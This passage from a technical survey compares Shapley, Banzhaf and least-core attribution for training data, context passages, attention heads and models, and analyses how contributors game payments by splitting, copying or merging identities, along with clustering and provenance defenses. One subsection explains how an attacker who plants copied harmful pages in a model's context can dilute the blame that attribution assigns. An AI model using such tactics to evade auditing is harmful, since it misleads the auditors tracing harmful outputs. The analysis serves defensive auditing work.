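The Banzhaf value had a higher AUC than all ten versions of Beta Shapley, including the ordinary Shapley value, on eight of the 12 datasets. The egalitarian least core had a higher AUC than Banzhaf on five datasets and a lower one on seven.

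The most successful rules lay between Banzhaf and the worst-case methods. Li and colleagues fit an additive game to v by minimizing

$$\sum_{S \subseteq N} \Bigl| v(S) - b - \sum_{i \in S} x_i \Bigr|^{p}.$$

With p = 2 the result is the Banzhaf value. A larger p gives more weight to coalitions with large errors, and as p grows without limit only the largest error matters. Setting p = 5 beat Banzhaf on 11 of the 12 datasets, while minimizing only the largest error beat Banzhaf on four. The gains with p = 5 ranged from almost nothing (26.74 against 26.67 on a spam dataset) to about a third (2.48 against 1.85 on a letter-recognition dataset).

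On the six datasets with more than 30 features, the researchers had to estimate the nonlinear rules' scores from samples of coalitions, which may have put those rules at a disadvantage. A user would have to choose p = 5 in advance, and the published results don't test a method for choosing p. The researchers also counted a high model output for the chosen class as success, so the results measure support for that output and not whether it is correct.

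### Random deletion and the Banzhaf value

The same link between additive fits and semivalues explains ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced for context passages in 2024. It deletes each sentence with probability 1/2 and fits a linear model to the measured values v(S). Let z_i be 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is deleted. Independent deletions make these variables uncorrelated, so with unlimited samples and ordinary least squares, each coefficient is

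$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(v(S), z_i\bigr)}{\operatorname{Var}(z_i)} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[v(S) \mid i \in S\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[v(S) \mid i \notin S\bigr] = \phi_i^{\mathrm{Bz}}.$$

If each sentence is instead present with probability p, the same regression gives the weighted Banzhaf value.

ContextCite's scores differ from raw Banzhaf scores in two ways. ContextCite uses the log-odds of the response as the value function, which magnifies changes in probability near 0 and 1. It also fits the model with LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes large coefficients and sets many of them to zero. With LASSO, a few dozen deletions can be enough for a long context, provided that only a few sentences matter.

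The LASSO penalty can remove redundant passages from the list. In the passage game, the Banzhaf scores are 3/4 for the page that names the founder and 1/4 for each of the two biographies. With unlimited samples, LASSO subtracts the same amount from each score and replaces negative results with zero. If that amount is 1/4, the naming page scores 1/2 and both biographies score 0, although the model cannot answer without at least one of them. An auditor who uses LASSO to find every source of a statement should delete all the zero-scored passages together and check that the model still gives the same response.

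### Scores for words and retrieved documents

Sentence scores are too coarse when a sentence contains several facts. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, score single tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model processes. Instead of deleting tokens and running the model again, they use a nearest-neighbor vote:

1. For every token in the context, store a numerical representation of the text just before it.
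2. For the response token under study, find the stored representations most similar to that of the text before it.
3. Let the corresponding context tokens vote, with more weight for greater similarity. A coalition's value is 1 if the response token wins the vote and 0 otherwise.
4. Calculate the exact Shapley values by counting the coalitions in which each context token changes the result.

Xiao and colleagues report that this improved accuracy by 11% to 23% over earlier methods on two tests of word-level attribution. On Natural Questions, a set of real search questions, precision rose by about 3.2%. These gains don't show that the Shapley value is better than the Banzhaf value behind ContextCite, because the two methods also use different value functions.

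This value function also leaves out some causes of an answer. A context token can have a positive score only if it is identical to the response token, since any other token counts as a vote against it. If the response names the founder's birthplace, the biographies can receive credit for containing the city's name, but the page that names the founder cannot, even though the model needs it. The method is therefore better suited to finding text that supports a particular word than to finding everything the model used.

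*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) applies the Shapley value to whole documents used to generate a summary, and stresses that a document's worth depends on what else the search returned. A relevant document may add little if another already contains the same facts, so relevance alone is a poor basis for payment.

*Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) uses Shapley values to reorder passages and discard those of little use. It also shows that if the value function is a sum of separate games for separate blocks of passages, each passage's score can be computed within its own block. Two independent blocks of ten passages then require about 2,000 evaluations instead of a million. This result holds for every semivalue, by linearity and consistency.

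### Least-core credit for documents

Harris and colleagues tested ways to approximate the least core for questions with 32 documents each. Their main method, constraint generation, starts by finding the best scores for a few coalitions. It then searches for a coalition whose total score is too far below its value, adds it as a constraint, and repeats. If v takes only the values 0 and 1 and adding documents never lowers it, only the constraints for minimal winning coalitions matter. These are sets of documents that are enough to answer the question, but no longer enough if any document is removed.

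The search method determined which documents received credit. When the researchers sampled 4,096 coalitions at random, 72% of the irrelevant documents received some credit. Many random coalitions contained an irrelevant document along with useful ones, and when the model answered correctly from such a coalition, the solver could satisfy its constraint by crediting the irrelevant document.

When a language model instead proposed the coalitions to check, at most 2% of the irrelevant documents received credit, but as many as 47% of the documents that could answer the question alone received none. This method typically needed 64 to 145 model calls, compared with 8,192. If credit determined payment, its errors would mostly leave useful contributors underpaid, whereas random sampling would mistakenly pay contributors who added nothing.

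Harris and colleagues also show that errors in very few coalitions can greatly change the least core. In their example, a question has 32 documents, and the model needs all 16 documents in group A. Because of a grading error, the estimated value function also counts a success whenever all 16 documents in group B are present. (The published formula has "and" where the argument needs "or".) The two value functions disagree on only about one coalition in 65,000, yet the largest shortfall in the least core and group B's share of the payment both rise from 0 to 1/2.

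The error changes the Shapley value as much as it changes the least core. It makes all 32 documents interchangeable, so any rule that satisfies symmetry and efficiency must give each of them 1/32.

All the methods in these experiments are meant to approximate the least core, so the results don't show whether Shapley or Banzhaf scores would credit documents better. None of these context studies applies both Shapley and Banzhaf to the same redundant or complementary passages. The formulas suggest the choice could matter for redundant passages, as it does for complementary ones. Suppose any one of five pages raises the probability of an answer by 0.9, the other four then add nothing, and a sixth page always adds 0.1. Each of the five gets a Shapley value of 0.18, which ranks it above the sixth, but a Banzhaf value of about 0.06, which ranks it below.

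Harris and colleagues' synthetic questions would suit such a test. A model can answer each question either from one complete document or by combining two to ten partial ones, so the documents include both substitutes and complements.

### Attention heads, circuits and whole models

Research on network components relies mostly on the Shapley value. *Circuit Fingerprints* uses it to weight the query, key and value signals of an attention head when tracing which earlier components influence that head. Using Banzhaf scores instead could not change the order of the three signals, because in any three-player game each player's Shapley score exceeds its Banzhaf score by the same amount, one-twelfth of the three-way effect. The weights can still change, since the Shapley scores add up to the head's total importance and the Banzhaf scores generally do not.

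*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) uses scores based on the Shapley value to decide which attention heads to remove from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The value of a group of heads is the joint entropy of the positions they attend to most, which measures how unpredictable their combined attention is. The scores include only the effects of single heads and pairs of heads. Removing the lowest-scored 20% of heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, while random removal raised it to about 38.0. Random removal sometimes did better when fewer than about 12% of the heads were removed.

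This is weak evidence for Shapley values. In a game whose value is joint entropy, two heads that carry the same information have a negative pair effect, because the second head adds less than it would alone. The Shapley value of this game would therefore reduce their scores. Bouchaffra gives the effect a positive sign, so heads gain credit for duplicating one another.

The study's finding that heads in BERT, another early language model, are highly redundant may also be an artifact of the sample size. Nearly every pair of heads had an estimated overlap of 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500, the number of examples. The calculation gives this number whenever each head produces a distinct output for every example, even if the heads are unrelated.

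Players described as "attention heads" may be statistics about the heads rather than the heads themselves. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) trains a separate classifier on such statistics to predict whether a language model's answer is correct, then applies SHAP to the classifier. Because the experiment removes inputs from the classifier and leaves the language model unchanged, a high score means that a head's statistics help predict correctness, not that the head helps produce correct answers.

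None of these studies compares Shapley, Banzhaf and the least core on the same heads or circuits. Researchers who have evaluated every coalition in a small circuit to calculate exact Shapley values can compute the other scores from the same results, without running the model again.

The players can also be whole models. *Multi-Resolution Attribution from Adaptive Routing State* (2026) calculates exact Shapley values for 18 models on 880 programming tasks, where a coalition solves a task if at least one member does. The Shapley value divides the credit for each task equally among the models that solve it. Ranking the models by Shapley value gave almost the same order as ranking them by the number of tasks they solved, with a Kendall correlation of 0.98.

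The Banzhaf value would probably produce a different ranking. If k models solve a task, the Banzhaf value gives each of them 1/2^{k−1}, while the Shapley value gives each 1/k. Solving a task that only one other model can solve would therefore count as much as solving 65,536 tasks that all 18 models solve, compared with nine such tasks under Shapley. The Banzhaf ranking would depend almost entirely on rarely solved tasks. This might suit someone choosing models to complement one another, but it would be a poor measure of how often each model succeeds.

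## Contributors who split, copy or merge their identities

In the experiments described so far, researchers fixed the list of players before calculating any scores. When scores determine payments or blame, the people who supply the data can often change that list. A contributor can divide a dataset among several accounts, submit the same data under several names, or register jointly with others. Misreporting what the data are worth is a separate kind of attack, and none of these changes require it.

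### Splitting a dataset among several accounts

*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives an example with two contributors, A and B, whose data are worth 1 together and nothing separately. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If A splits its data between two accounts, and the model needs the data from both accounts as well as B's, each of the three players gets 1/3, so A's total rises to 2/3. The model might need both accounts if, for example, they hold examples of two different rare classes, or the two halves of a set of translations.

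The same calculation works for any semivalue. Let p_n(s) be the weight that the semivalue gives each coalition of s other players in a game of n players. Before the split, A adds value only when it joins B, so it scores p₂(1). If A splits into r identities, each of them adds value only when it joins all r other players. A's gain is therefore

$$r\,p_{r+1}(r) - p_2(1).$$

For the Shapley value, p_{r+1}(r) is 1/(r + 1), and for the raw Banzhaf value it is 1/2^r. The table gives A's total score.

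| A's identities | Shapley | Raw Banzhaf | Normalized Banzhaf | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 1/4 | 4/5 | 4 |

The contributor's total raw Banzhaf value is unchanged with two identities, as 2-efficiency requires, and falls from three onwards. Under normalized Banzhaf, the contributor gains as much from splitting as under Shapley, because all r + 1 players are interchangeable after the split and share a fixed total. A platform that adopts the Banzhaf value to discourage splitting and then rescales the scores to match its budget loses that protection in this game.

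With n necessary contributors instead of two, splitting into r identities multiplies a contributor's Shapley total by nr/(n + r − 1). For r = 2, this factor equals the upper limit that Aziz and colleagues proved for voting games. Splitting multiplies the raw Banzhaf total by r/2^{r−1} for any n.

Under the raw Banzhaf value, a contributor can sometimes gain by splitting into three or more identities. If a contributor has three archives and any two are enough to answer a question, registering them separately earns more total credit than registering them as one. The lone player who divided three votes in the voting game gained in the same way.

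Splitting can also pay when no one's data are necessary. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call this a shell company attack, because the contributor spreads a fixed dataset over subsidiaries. They assume that all examples come from the same distribution, so the expected value U(s) of a training set depends only on its size s. They prove that splitting a dataset in two raises its owner's expected Shapley total if

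$$U(s+3) - 3U(s+2) + 3U(s+1) - U(s) > 0.$$

Typical learning curves meet this condition. Each extra example helps less than the one before, and the decline itself slows down.

Suppose each batch of data halves a model's remaining error, so s batches are worth 1 − 1/2^s. Contributors A and B own two batches each, and each has a Shapley value of 0.469. If A registers its two batches under separate identities, its total rises to 0.5 and B's score falls to 0.4375, although the training data are the same. A's raw Banzhaf total stays at 0.469 after the split.

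Burnat and Davidson measured such gains with eight contributors and a simple classifier. Splitting one contributor's data into two, three or four disjoint parts multiplied that contributor's total Shapley value by 1.37, 1.60 and 1.78. If all eight contributors had been necessary, the formula above would have given 1.78, 2.40 and 2.91.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Burnat and Davidson prove that no payment rule can have both of the following properties:

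- Every registered identity receives exactly its Shapley value in the game among registered identities.
- No contributor can raise its total payment by registering under several identities.

The two-player example proves the theorem. The first property fixes every payment, so A must receive 1/2 before the split and 2/3 after it, which violates the second property. The theorem holds even if adding data never lowers the value and every coalition is worth 0 or 1.

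The example shows that every rule satisfying symmetry and efficiency is vulnerable to manipulation by splitting, including the egalitarian least core and the nucleolus. The theorem as stated shows little more than that the Shapley value is. Symmetry and efficiency give each player 1/2 in the first game and 1/3 in the second, without linearity or the null player axiom. Van den Brink's theorem on collusion also shows a conflict with efficiency, but there the colluding players remain in the game.

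A platform can get around the theorem by learning who owns which accounts, or by charging for each extra one. In the two-player game, a second account raises A's Shapley total by 1/6, a third by 1/12 and a fourth by 1/20. If each extra account costs 0.06, A stops at three. To prevent splitting entirely, the fee would have to be at least a sixth of the combined value of everyone's data, which would also keep out many small contributors.

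### Copying data under several names

Copying needs even less planning, because digital data cost almost nothing to duplicate. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) describes two sellers with identical data, each with a Shapley value of 1/2. If one of them sells a copy under a second name, its share rises to 2/3. *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson, 2023) gives the share after K copies as (1 + K)/(2 + K), so eight copies are enough for 90% of the revenue.

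Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, worked out how copying affects every semivalue. They assume that a player's marginal contribution never grows as the coalition gets larger, and that a copy adds nothing to a coalition that already contains the same data.

In their example, player i adds 3 to the empty coalition, an average of 2 to one other player, and 1 to both other players. The Shapley value gives these three sizes equal weight, so i scores 2. If i makes one copy, only the first of its two identities to arrive contributes anything. That first arrival comes before both other players in half of the arrival orders, between them in a third, and after both in a sixth. The new total is

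$$3 \cdot \tfrac12 + 2 \cdot \tfrac13 + 1 \cdot \tfrac16 = \tfrac73.$$

Copying makes i's data arrive earlier on average, when they add more value. As i adds copies, the total approaches 3, the value of i's data alone, with each copy raising the total by less than the one before.

Under the Banzhaf value, the three sizes have weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, both before and after the first copy, so i's total stays at 2. More generally, after k copies there are k + 1 identities, and each contributes only if the other k are absent, which has a probability of 1/2^k. Copying therefore multiplies the raw Banzhaf total by

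$$\frac{k+1}{2^k}.$$

This factor is 1 for one copy, 3/4 for two, 1/2 for three and about 0.02 for nine. Under leave-one-out, a single copy reduces the total to zero.

Han and colleagues' general condition compares the weights before and after copying. With w_s as the semivalue's weight on coalitions of s other players, let w_s^{(k)} be the combined weight for all k + 1 identities after k copies. Copying never pays, in any game that meets the two assumptions, exactly when

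$$\sum_{s=0}^{q} w_s^{(k)} \;\le\; \sum_{s=0}^{q} w_s \qquad \text{for every } q \text{ and } k.$$

Copying must not increase the total weight on coalitions up to any given size, because contributions are largest in small coalitions. The Shapley value fails this condition, since one copy in the example raises the total weight on the empty coalition from 1/3 to 1/2.

Han and colleagues use this condition to design a "Robust Shapley value", which gives less weight to small coalitions. In the example, it gives i 3/2 before copying and 4/3 after one copy. It does not satisfy efficiency, because the scores can add up to less than the value of the full set.

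### Why different data call for different attacks

Copying can lower an owner's total Shapley score. If A and C are both necessary for an answer, each scores 1/2. If A's owner submits a second copy, the result is the passage game, where the two copies score 1/6 each and their owner's total falls to 1/3. Owners gain by splitting data that only work in combination and by copying data that others can replace.

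Raising the presence probability τ in the weighted Banzhaf value increases the reward for splitting and reduces the reward for copying. In the two-player game, splitting in two multiplies A's score by 2τ, while making one copy multiplies it by 2(1 − τ). At τ = 0.9 these factors are 1.8 and 0.2, and at τ = 0.1 they are reversed. Only the standard Banzhaf value, with τ = 1/2, is neutral towards both. The Shapley value averages over all τ, so a contributor can gain by splitting in some games and by copying in others.

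Copying can hurt other contributors even when the copier gains nothing from it. Falconer and colleagues call a value weakly robust if copying never raises the copier's reward, and strictly robust if copying leaves that reward unchanged. The raw Banzhaf value is only weakly robust, and a spiteful contributor may copy anyway, accepting a lower reward to hurt a competitor.

In the game with two identical sellers, a seller who adds one copy of itself lowers the other seller's raw Banzhaf score from 1/2 to 1/4 without reducing its own total of 1/2. If the platform then rescales the scores, the copier's share of the payment rises from 1/2 to 2/3, the same as under Shapley.

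Experiments on trained models agree with the main results. In *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*, Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019) gave an honest party images of the digits 0 and 8, and a copying party images of 2 and 8. As the copying party added replicas, up to four, its combined Shapley value rose and the honest party's fell.

Han and colleagues ran experiments on a forest-type dataset and two image collections, with three to five honest contributors and one copier. The copier's share of the total score rose with each copy under Shapley but not under Banzhaf or the Robust Shapley value. They plotted shares, so the Banzhaf result applies to normalized scores. Normalizing made copying profitable in the game with identical sellers, but this result shows that it need not do so when honest contributors own different examples.

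### How copying can hide responsibility

Contributors want a high score if they expect payment and a low score if they expect blame. The properties that make raw Banzhaf and leave-one-out useful against copying in a market can therefore help someone who plants harmful data avoid blame. The figures below are inferred from the formulas, not measured in experiments.

Suppose an attacker plants ten pages in a model's context. The table gives the ten pages' total score for a harmful output with a value of 1.

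| The harmful output appears when | Shapley | Raw Banzhaf | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| any one of the ten is present | 1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| all ten are present | 1 | 0.02 | 10 |
| an honest page and any one of the ten are present | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 |

In the first case, the ten pages are copies and nothing else contributes to the output. If the auditor treats them as one player, that player scores 1 under all three rules. If the auditor scores them separately, their scores add up to 1 only under Shapley.

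Rescaling the Banzhaf scores does not reliably fix the problem. Suppose the ten copies raise the probability of a harmful output by 0.9, while an unrelated page always adds 0.1. The copies' share of the total is 90% under Shapley but about 15% under normalized Banzhaf.

Shapley scores can also understate the attacker's role. In the last row of the table, the copies receive blame only in arrival orders where the honest page comes first. That is one order in eleven, so the honest page gets 10/11 of the blame. If the attacker had planted a single page, each page would have received 1/2.

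An auditor who suspects that several pages have a common source should therefore score them as a group, or at least delete them together. This requires identifying the group, which is also the main difficulty in defending payments.

### When contributors gain by merging

Contributors who own similar data can benefit from registering as one contributor. Suppose the passage game has ten interchangeable biographies instead of two, each from a different publisher. Because each biography can replace the others, the ten publishers have a combined Shapley value of only 1/11. If they all merge, the merged publisher is as necessary as page C and receives 1/2.

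Partial mergers are less attractive under Shapley. If two of the ten merge, their combined score falls from 2/110 to 1/90, because eight competitors remain and the pair now counts as one player instead of two. At least eight of the ten would have to merge to raise their combined score.

A merger of two publishers doesn't change their combined raw Banzhaf value, but in this game any merger of three or more increases it. Three publishers raise their combined value from 3/1,024 to 4/1,024 by merging, and all ten raise it from 10/1,024 to 1/2. The rule penalizes owners who hold the same data separately, whether one person made the copies or the publishers gathered the facts independently, so it discourages false identities but also encourages independent publishers to form a cartel.

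### Scoring clusters of similar data

Burnat and Davidson's defense, the quotient semivalue, changes the players instead of the weights:

1. Compare the submitted items and link those that appear to be the same or closely related. The evidence can be matching files, similar numerical representations, source identifiers or license records.
2. Put all items that are connected by a chain of links into one cluster.
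3. Replace each cluster with a standard version, for example by removing duplicates or fixing the cluster's total weight in training.
4. Calculate a semivalue with the clusters as players.
5. Divide each cluster's score among the identities that contributed to it.

A manipulation has no effect on a contributor's total if it leaves the clusters and their standard versions unchanged, and if the contributor's identities together keep the same share of each cluster. This holds for every semivalue. When the conditions hold only approximately, and each original cluster that pays the contributor still has a counterpart, Burnat and Davidson prove that the total can change by at most

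$$A + L + D + 2K\eta.$$

A is the amount the contributor can gain by increasing its share of its existing clusters. L is the value of manipulated data that end up in new clusters, and D is the change in the scores of the old clusters. K is the number of clusters after the manipulation, and η is the largest estimation error in any cluster's score. The bound does not cover a contributor who causes several of its own clusters to merge.

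The method was tested on an artificial classification task with eight contributors, each with 60 examples, over 50 random seeds. The table shows the attacker's total score after the attack divided by the total before it, so a value of 1 means the total did not change. The similarity method linked nearly identical examples. The last two columns assume that the platform knows the true owner of every account.

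| Attack | Shapley | Raw Banzhaf | Cluster Shapley, similarity | Cluster Shapley, known owners | Cluster raw Banzhaf, known owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies under extra identities | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Disjoint split into three | 1.60 | 0.93 | 1.61 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Copies with a little added noise gave the same results as exact copies. Beta Shapley with α = β = 2, which favors medium-sized coalitions, was between Shapley and Banzhaf, at 1.48 for copies and 1.41 for splits. Leave-one-out totals fell to about 0.4 of their former level, but they varied so much between runs that this figure means little.

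Clustering removed the profit from copying but had no effect on disjoint splits, because the separate parts contain no similar examples to link. Source identifiers for individual examples had the same weakness. Preventing such splits requires evidence about the accounts, such as shared payment details or licenses. It is impossible to tell from the submitted data alone whether two accounts with identical data belong to one person or two.

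In the raw Banzhaf column, neither attack was profitable, even without clustering. However, a platform with a fixed budget would have to normalize these scores, and Burnat and Davidson did not test normalized Banzhaf. Their bound extends to normalized scores only if the raw total stays well above zero and changes little during the attack. For an auditor, the 0.70 means that an attacker who made copies would receive 30% less blame.

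### When clustering makes manipulation easier

Clustering can link independent contributors by mistake. To measure the effect, Burnat and Davidson started from correct clusters and added random false links between unrelated contributors. They then divided each cluster's score equally among its identities. During a near-copy attack, the attacker's gain rose as false links were added.

| False-link rate | Attacker's gain |
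|---|---|
| 0% | 0.96 |
| 5% | 1.20 |
| 10% | 1.43 |
| 20% | 1.89 |
| 40% | 2.46 |

Ordinary Shapley scores gave the attacker a gain of 1.71, so at a false-link rate of 20% the defense was worse than no defense. Missing links did much less damage. When the researchers removed 40% of the correct links and added no false ones, the attacker's gain was only 1.13.

The main reason is that each cluster's score is divided equally among its identities. If a cluster contains an honest contributor and an attacker with one identity, each gets half of the score. If the attacker registers two more identities, its share rises to three quarters. In a separate set of runs, dividing the score according to the number of distinct examples from each identity reduced the gain at a 20% false-link rate from 1.80 to 1.38. This works only if the platform has a fixed rule for deciding who owns an example that several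 identities submitted.

Correctly linking similar data can also change what honest contributors receive. If a platform clusters the pages of the ten independent publishers, it effectively merges them. Their combined Shapley value then rises from 1/11 to 1/2, and page C's value falls.

The right similarity threshold depends on the kind of data. In tests with four contributors, thresholds of 0.90 or higher worked on photographs. On news articles, thresholds up to 0.90 worked, but 0.95 left the attacker with a gain of 1.78. The same amount of added noise left an image's representation with a similarity of 0.9998 to the original but reduced a typical article's similarity to about 0.92, so the 0.95 threshold missed the altered articles.

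Burnat and Davidson propose estimating a safe range for the threshold from the data before deployment. The threshold must be low enough to catch near-copies but high enough that chains of moderately similar items don't connect unrelated contributors. For a new image collection, STL-10, they predicted a range of 0.78 to 1.00. They then measured an attacker's gain of 1.70 at a threshold of 0.75 and 1.00 at thresholds of 0.80 and above.

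This confirms that the method can avoid harmful thresholds, but not that clustering helped on STL-10, where the attack gained nothing under ordinary Shapley scores either. On CIFAR-10 the gain without a defense was only 1.07. The attack probably had little effect in the image tests because each contributor had a different class of pictures, so nobody's data could replace anyone else's. The evidence is stronger for text, where clustering reduced the gain from 1.72 to 1.00 on news articles and from 1.90 to 1.01 on film reviews.

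These results only concern payments. If a platform calculates scores from the cleaned clusters but trains its final model on the raw submissions, the copies can still influence the model.

### Adding up scores for individual examples

Lee and colleagues defend against shell companies by calculating a Shapley value for every training example and adding up the scores of each contributor's examples:

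$$\mathrm{FGSV}(G) = \sum_{i \in G} \phi_i^{\mathrm{Sh}}.$$

The Faithful Group Shapley Value gives each contributor the sum of the Shapley values of its individual examples, whereas the usual group Shapley value treats each contributor as one player. When the examples are the players, splitting them among more accounts changes neither the game nor the contributor's total. Merging accounts has no effect either, so ten publishers could not gain by forming a cartel.

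Lee and colleagues prove that no other rule satisfies group versions of Shapley's four axioms together with faithfulness, which requires that a group's score not depend on how the remaining examples are grouped. If one group splits, faithfulness keeps every other group's score the same and efficiency keeps the overall total the same, so the parts' scores must add up to the original group's score. Repeating this until every group contains one example leaves the ordinary Shapley values. Adding up raw Banzhaf scores would resist regrouping just as well but would not satisfy efficiency.

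The researchers fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on 30 logos from each of four brands. They valued a training set by how likely it made the model to produce a set of 20 generated logos. They then split the Google and Sprite logos, dividing each brand's logos into groups of 20 and 10. Under the usual group Shapley value, both brands' shares rose substantially, and each received more credit than Vodafone for images the model generated when asked for a Vodafone logo. The faithful version gave stable shares. This was expected because regrouping cannot change its exact scores, so the experiment mainly shows how much the attack distorts the usual method's results.

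Values that change with the grouping can also mislead an auditor when nobody is cheating. Lee and colleagues took medical data on 442 people with diabetes and grouped the training examples in seven ways, using different combinations of sex, age and body mass index. Under the usual group Shapley value, the young, middle-aged and old each ranked as most valuable in at least one grouping. The faithful version always ranked the young first.

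Valuing every example individually could require far more computation than valuing a few contributors. Lee and colleagues estimate a group's total value directly, without adding up individual scores. At each coalition size, they compare coalitions that contain roughly the expected number of the group's examples and differ by swapping one example from the group for one outside it. If the value function is stable enough, the number of evaluations grows slightly faster than the number of examples. Estimating individual scores accurately enough to add them up can take a number of evaluations that grows roughly with the square of the number of examples.

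Copying remains a problem because each copy adds a new player. Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates first and describe a general defense against copying as an open problem. They also note that the raw Banzhaf value still gives credit to a "pure infringer", who contributes only copies of other people's data. If one owner's dataset is worth 1 and an infringer submits the same data, the raw Banzhaf value gives each of them 1/2, as does Shapley. Leave-one-out gives the infringer zero, but it also gives the owner zero.

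The method also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as one example, which may be obvious for photographs but not for text. A publisher who submits a long article as two pages creates an extra player, and if the model needs both pages, the publisher can gain just as A did by splitting its dataset.

Burnat and Davidson describe how to combine the two defenses. The platform clusters copies of the same example, calculates a Shapley value for each cluster, and then adds up the scores of each contributor's clusters. Clustering removes the benefit of copying, and adding up the scores removes the benefit of dividing distinct examples among accounts. They have not tested this combination, and it would still need a rule for clusters with several owners. It could also take a lot of computation, because most examples are unique, so there would be almost as many clusters as examples.

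### Records of origin

If a platform knows which data came first, it can treat originals and copies differently. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) averages marginal contributions only over arrival orders in which every original comes before the data derived from it. With one original and one exact copy, the original always arrives first and scores 1, while the copy scores 0. Weights can also make less trusted contributors tend to arrive later, when their data usually add less.

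In one experiment, eight providers supplied 100 images each. One provider owned original photographs, another supplied altered versions of them, and four used image generators trained on the first two providers' data. The remaining two copied existing images, and one of them also changed the labels at random. On handwritten digits, ordinary Shapley values gave substantial credit to the provider that copied images without changing their labels. When the researchers required originals to arrive first, that provider's score could become negative.

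This defense works against pure infringers only if the records are reliable, and Burnat and Davidson point out that the method does not check them. If a copier persuades the platform that its version is the original, the copier gets 1 and the true owner gets 0, which is worse for the owner than the equal split under ordinary Shapley values. The method's designers recommend changing one recorded relationship at a time to see which ones affect the scores most. In a test on income data, most changes moved the scores by less than 5%, but a few had much larger effects.

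### Value functions that ignore copies

Another approach keeps the Shapley value and changes the value function. Ohrimenko and colleagues designed one under which the copying party's combined score stayed equal to the honest party's, however many replicas it made. According to Falconer and colleagues, the full mechanism requires every seller to have its own prediction task, which limits its practical use.

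Falconer and colleagues study markets where sellers supply input features to a forecasting model. Removing a feature from a trained model means replacing its value, and many methods estimate the replacement from the remaining features. A copy of a feature then earns credit for revealing the original's value, even if the model never uses the copy. Falconer and colleagues instead draw the replacement independently of the other features, so a feature earns credit only if the model responds to it.

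They prove that this makes the Shapley value strictly robust for linear regression with noisy copies. With enough data, the regression gives each noisy copy a coefficient of zero, because the original contains the same information without the noise. Every copy therefore scores zero, and all other scores stay the same.

The proof holds only if the copies contain some noise, because a regression gives no basis for preferring an original over an exact copy. Drawing strongly related features independently can also produce combinations that never occur in real data, and the model's predictions for these may be meaningless. With few observations, both the coefficients of such features and the payments are unstable.

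Agarwal and colleagues earlier proposed multiplying each seller's Shapley value by a factor that shrinks as the seller's data become more similar to other sellers' data. This removes the incentive to copy, but it also penalizes honest sellers whose data are naturally similar and leaves part of the revenue undistributed. Falconer and colleagues add that a spiteful seller can still submit copies to reduce a competitor's payment.

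## Choosing or distorting the measure of value

Splitting or copying a dataset changes the list of players, but someone who can influence v(S) can change the scores without altering that list, because every solution concept takes the value function as given. The axioms do not prevent this, since they only specify how scores must relate to v, and the safety margin protects only against limited noise. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) describes data values as relative to the choice of value function and of weights on marginal contributions.

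This influence can belong to whoever runs the valuation, to contributors who take part in the training runs, or to whoever supplies the data used to measure performance.

### Value functions that are equally easy to defend

A machine-learning task usually determines how to train a model on the full dataset and how to tell which of two models is better. A cooperative game also needs a numerical value for every subset of the data. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, by Hannah Diehl and Ashia Wilson, describes three families of equally defensible value functions that can produce very different scores.

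Some measures of value differ only in how they treat small coalitions. Suppose an analyst fits an ordinary linear regression with 100 input variables to 1,000 records. With fewer than 100 records, the regression has no unique solution, so v(S) is undefined. The analyst could switch to ridge regression, which always has a unique solution, or could treat so few records as useless and give them the value of the empty set. Sometimes this choice is built into the software and the analyst doesn't notice it. OpenDataVal, a package for comparing valuation methods, ignores coalitions of fewer than five examples by default.

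Another family consists of increasing transformations of the same score. Mean squared error and its square root always agree on which of two models is better, but they can rank contributors differently. Suppose a model's mean squared error is 16 when it trains on A's data alone, 25 with B's alone, 9 with A's and C's, and 1 with B's and C's. In a three-player game, the Shapley and Banzhaf values both put A ahead of B by

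$$\tfrac12 \bigl[ v(A) - v(B) + v(AC) - v(BC) \bigr].$$

If v is minus the squared error, the difference is ½(9 − 8), so A ranks higher. If v is minus the square root of the squared error, the errors are 4, 5, 3 and 1 and the difference is ½(1 − 2), so B ranks higher.

The remaining family varies the cost of mistakes. One measure of a yes-or-no classifier is its net benefit,

$$\mathrm{NB}(S) = T(S) - \frac{p}{1-p}\,F(S),$$

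where T(S) and F(S) are the true-positive and false-positive rates after training on S. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 makes false positives count one and a half times as much. In medical diagnosis, for example, experts may have no precise figure for this cost.

### How far a biased evaluator can move the scores

Diehl and Wilson call a set of value functions gameable if a biased evaluator can, with little extra work, find the one that most favors a chosen group of players. In the exact version of the definition, the search may add only polynomially many evaluations of v to those needed to compute the scores under each candidate value function. When the evaluator estimates scores by sampling, the search must come within ε of the best result with probability at least 1 − δ, using a number of evaluations that grows polynomially with the number of players and in proportion to log(1/δ)/ε².

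An evaluator can provably manipulate a group's total score by choosing from a short list of value functions, or by varying the treatment of small coalitions or the cost ratio. The simplest method is to try every candidate. A semivalue is a sum over coalition sizes, so a faster method for small coalitions is to sort the sampled values by size and choose the most favorable treatment for each size separately. Net benefit, and therefore a group's total score, is linear in the cost factor p/(1 − p), so the best choice is at one end of the permitted range.

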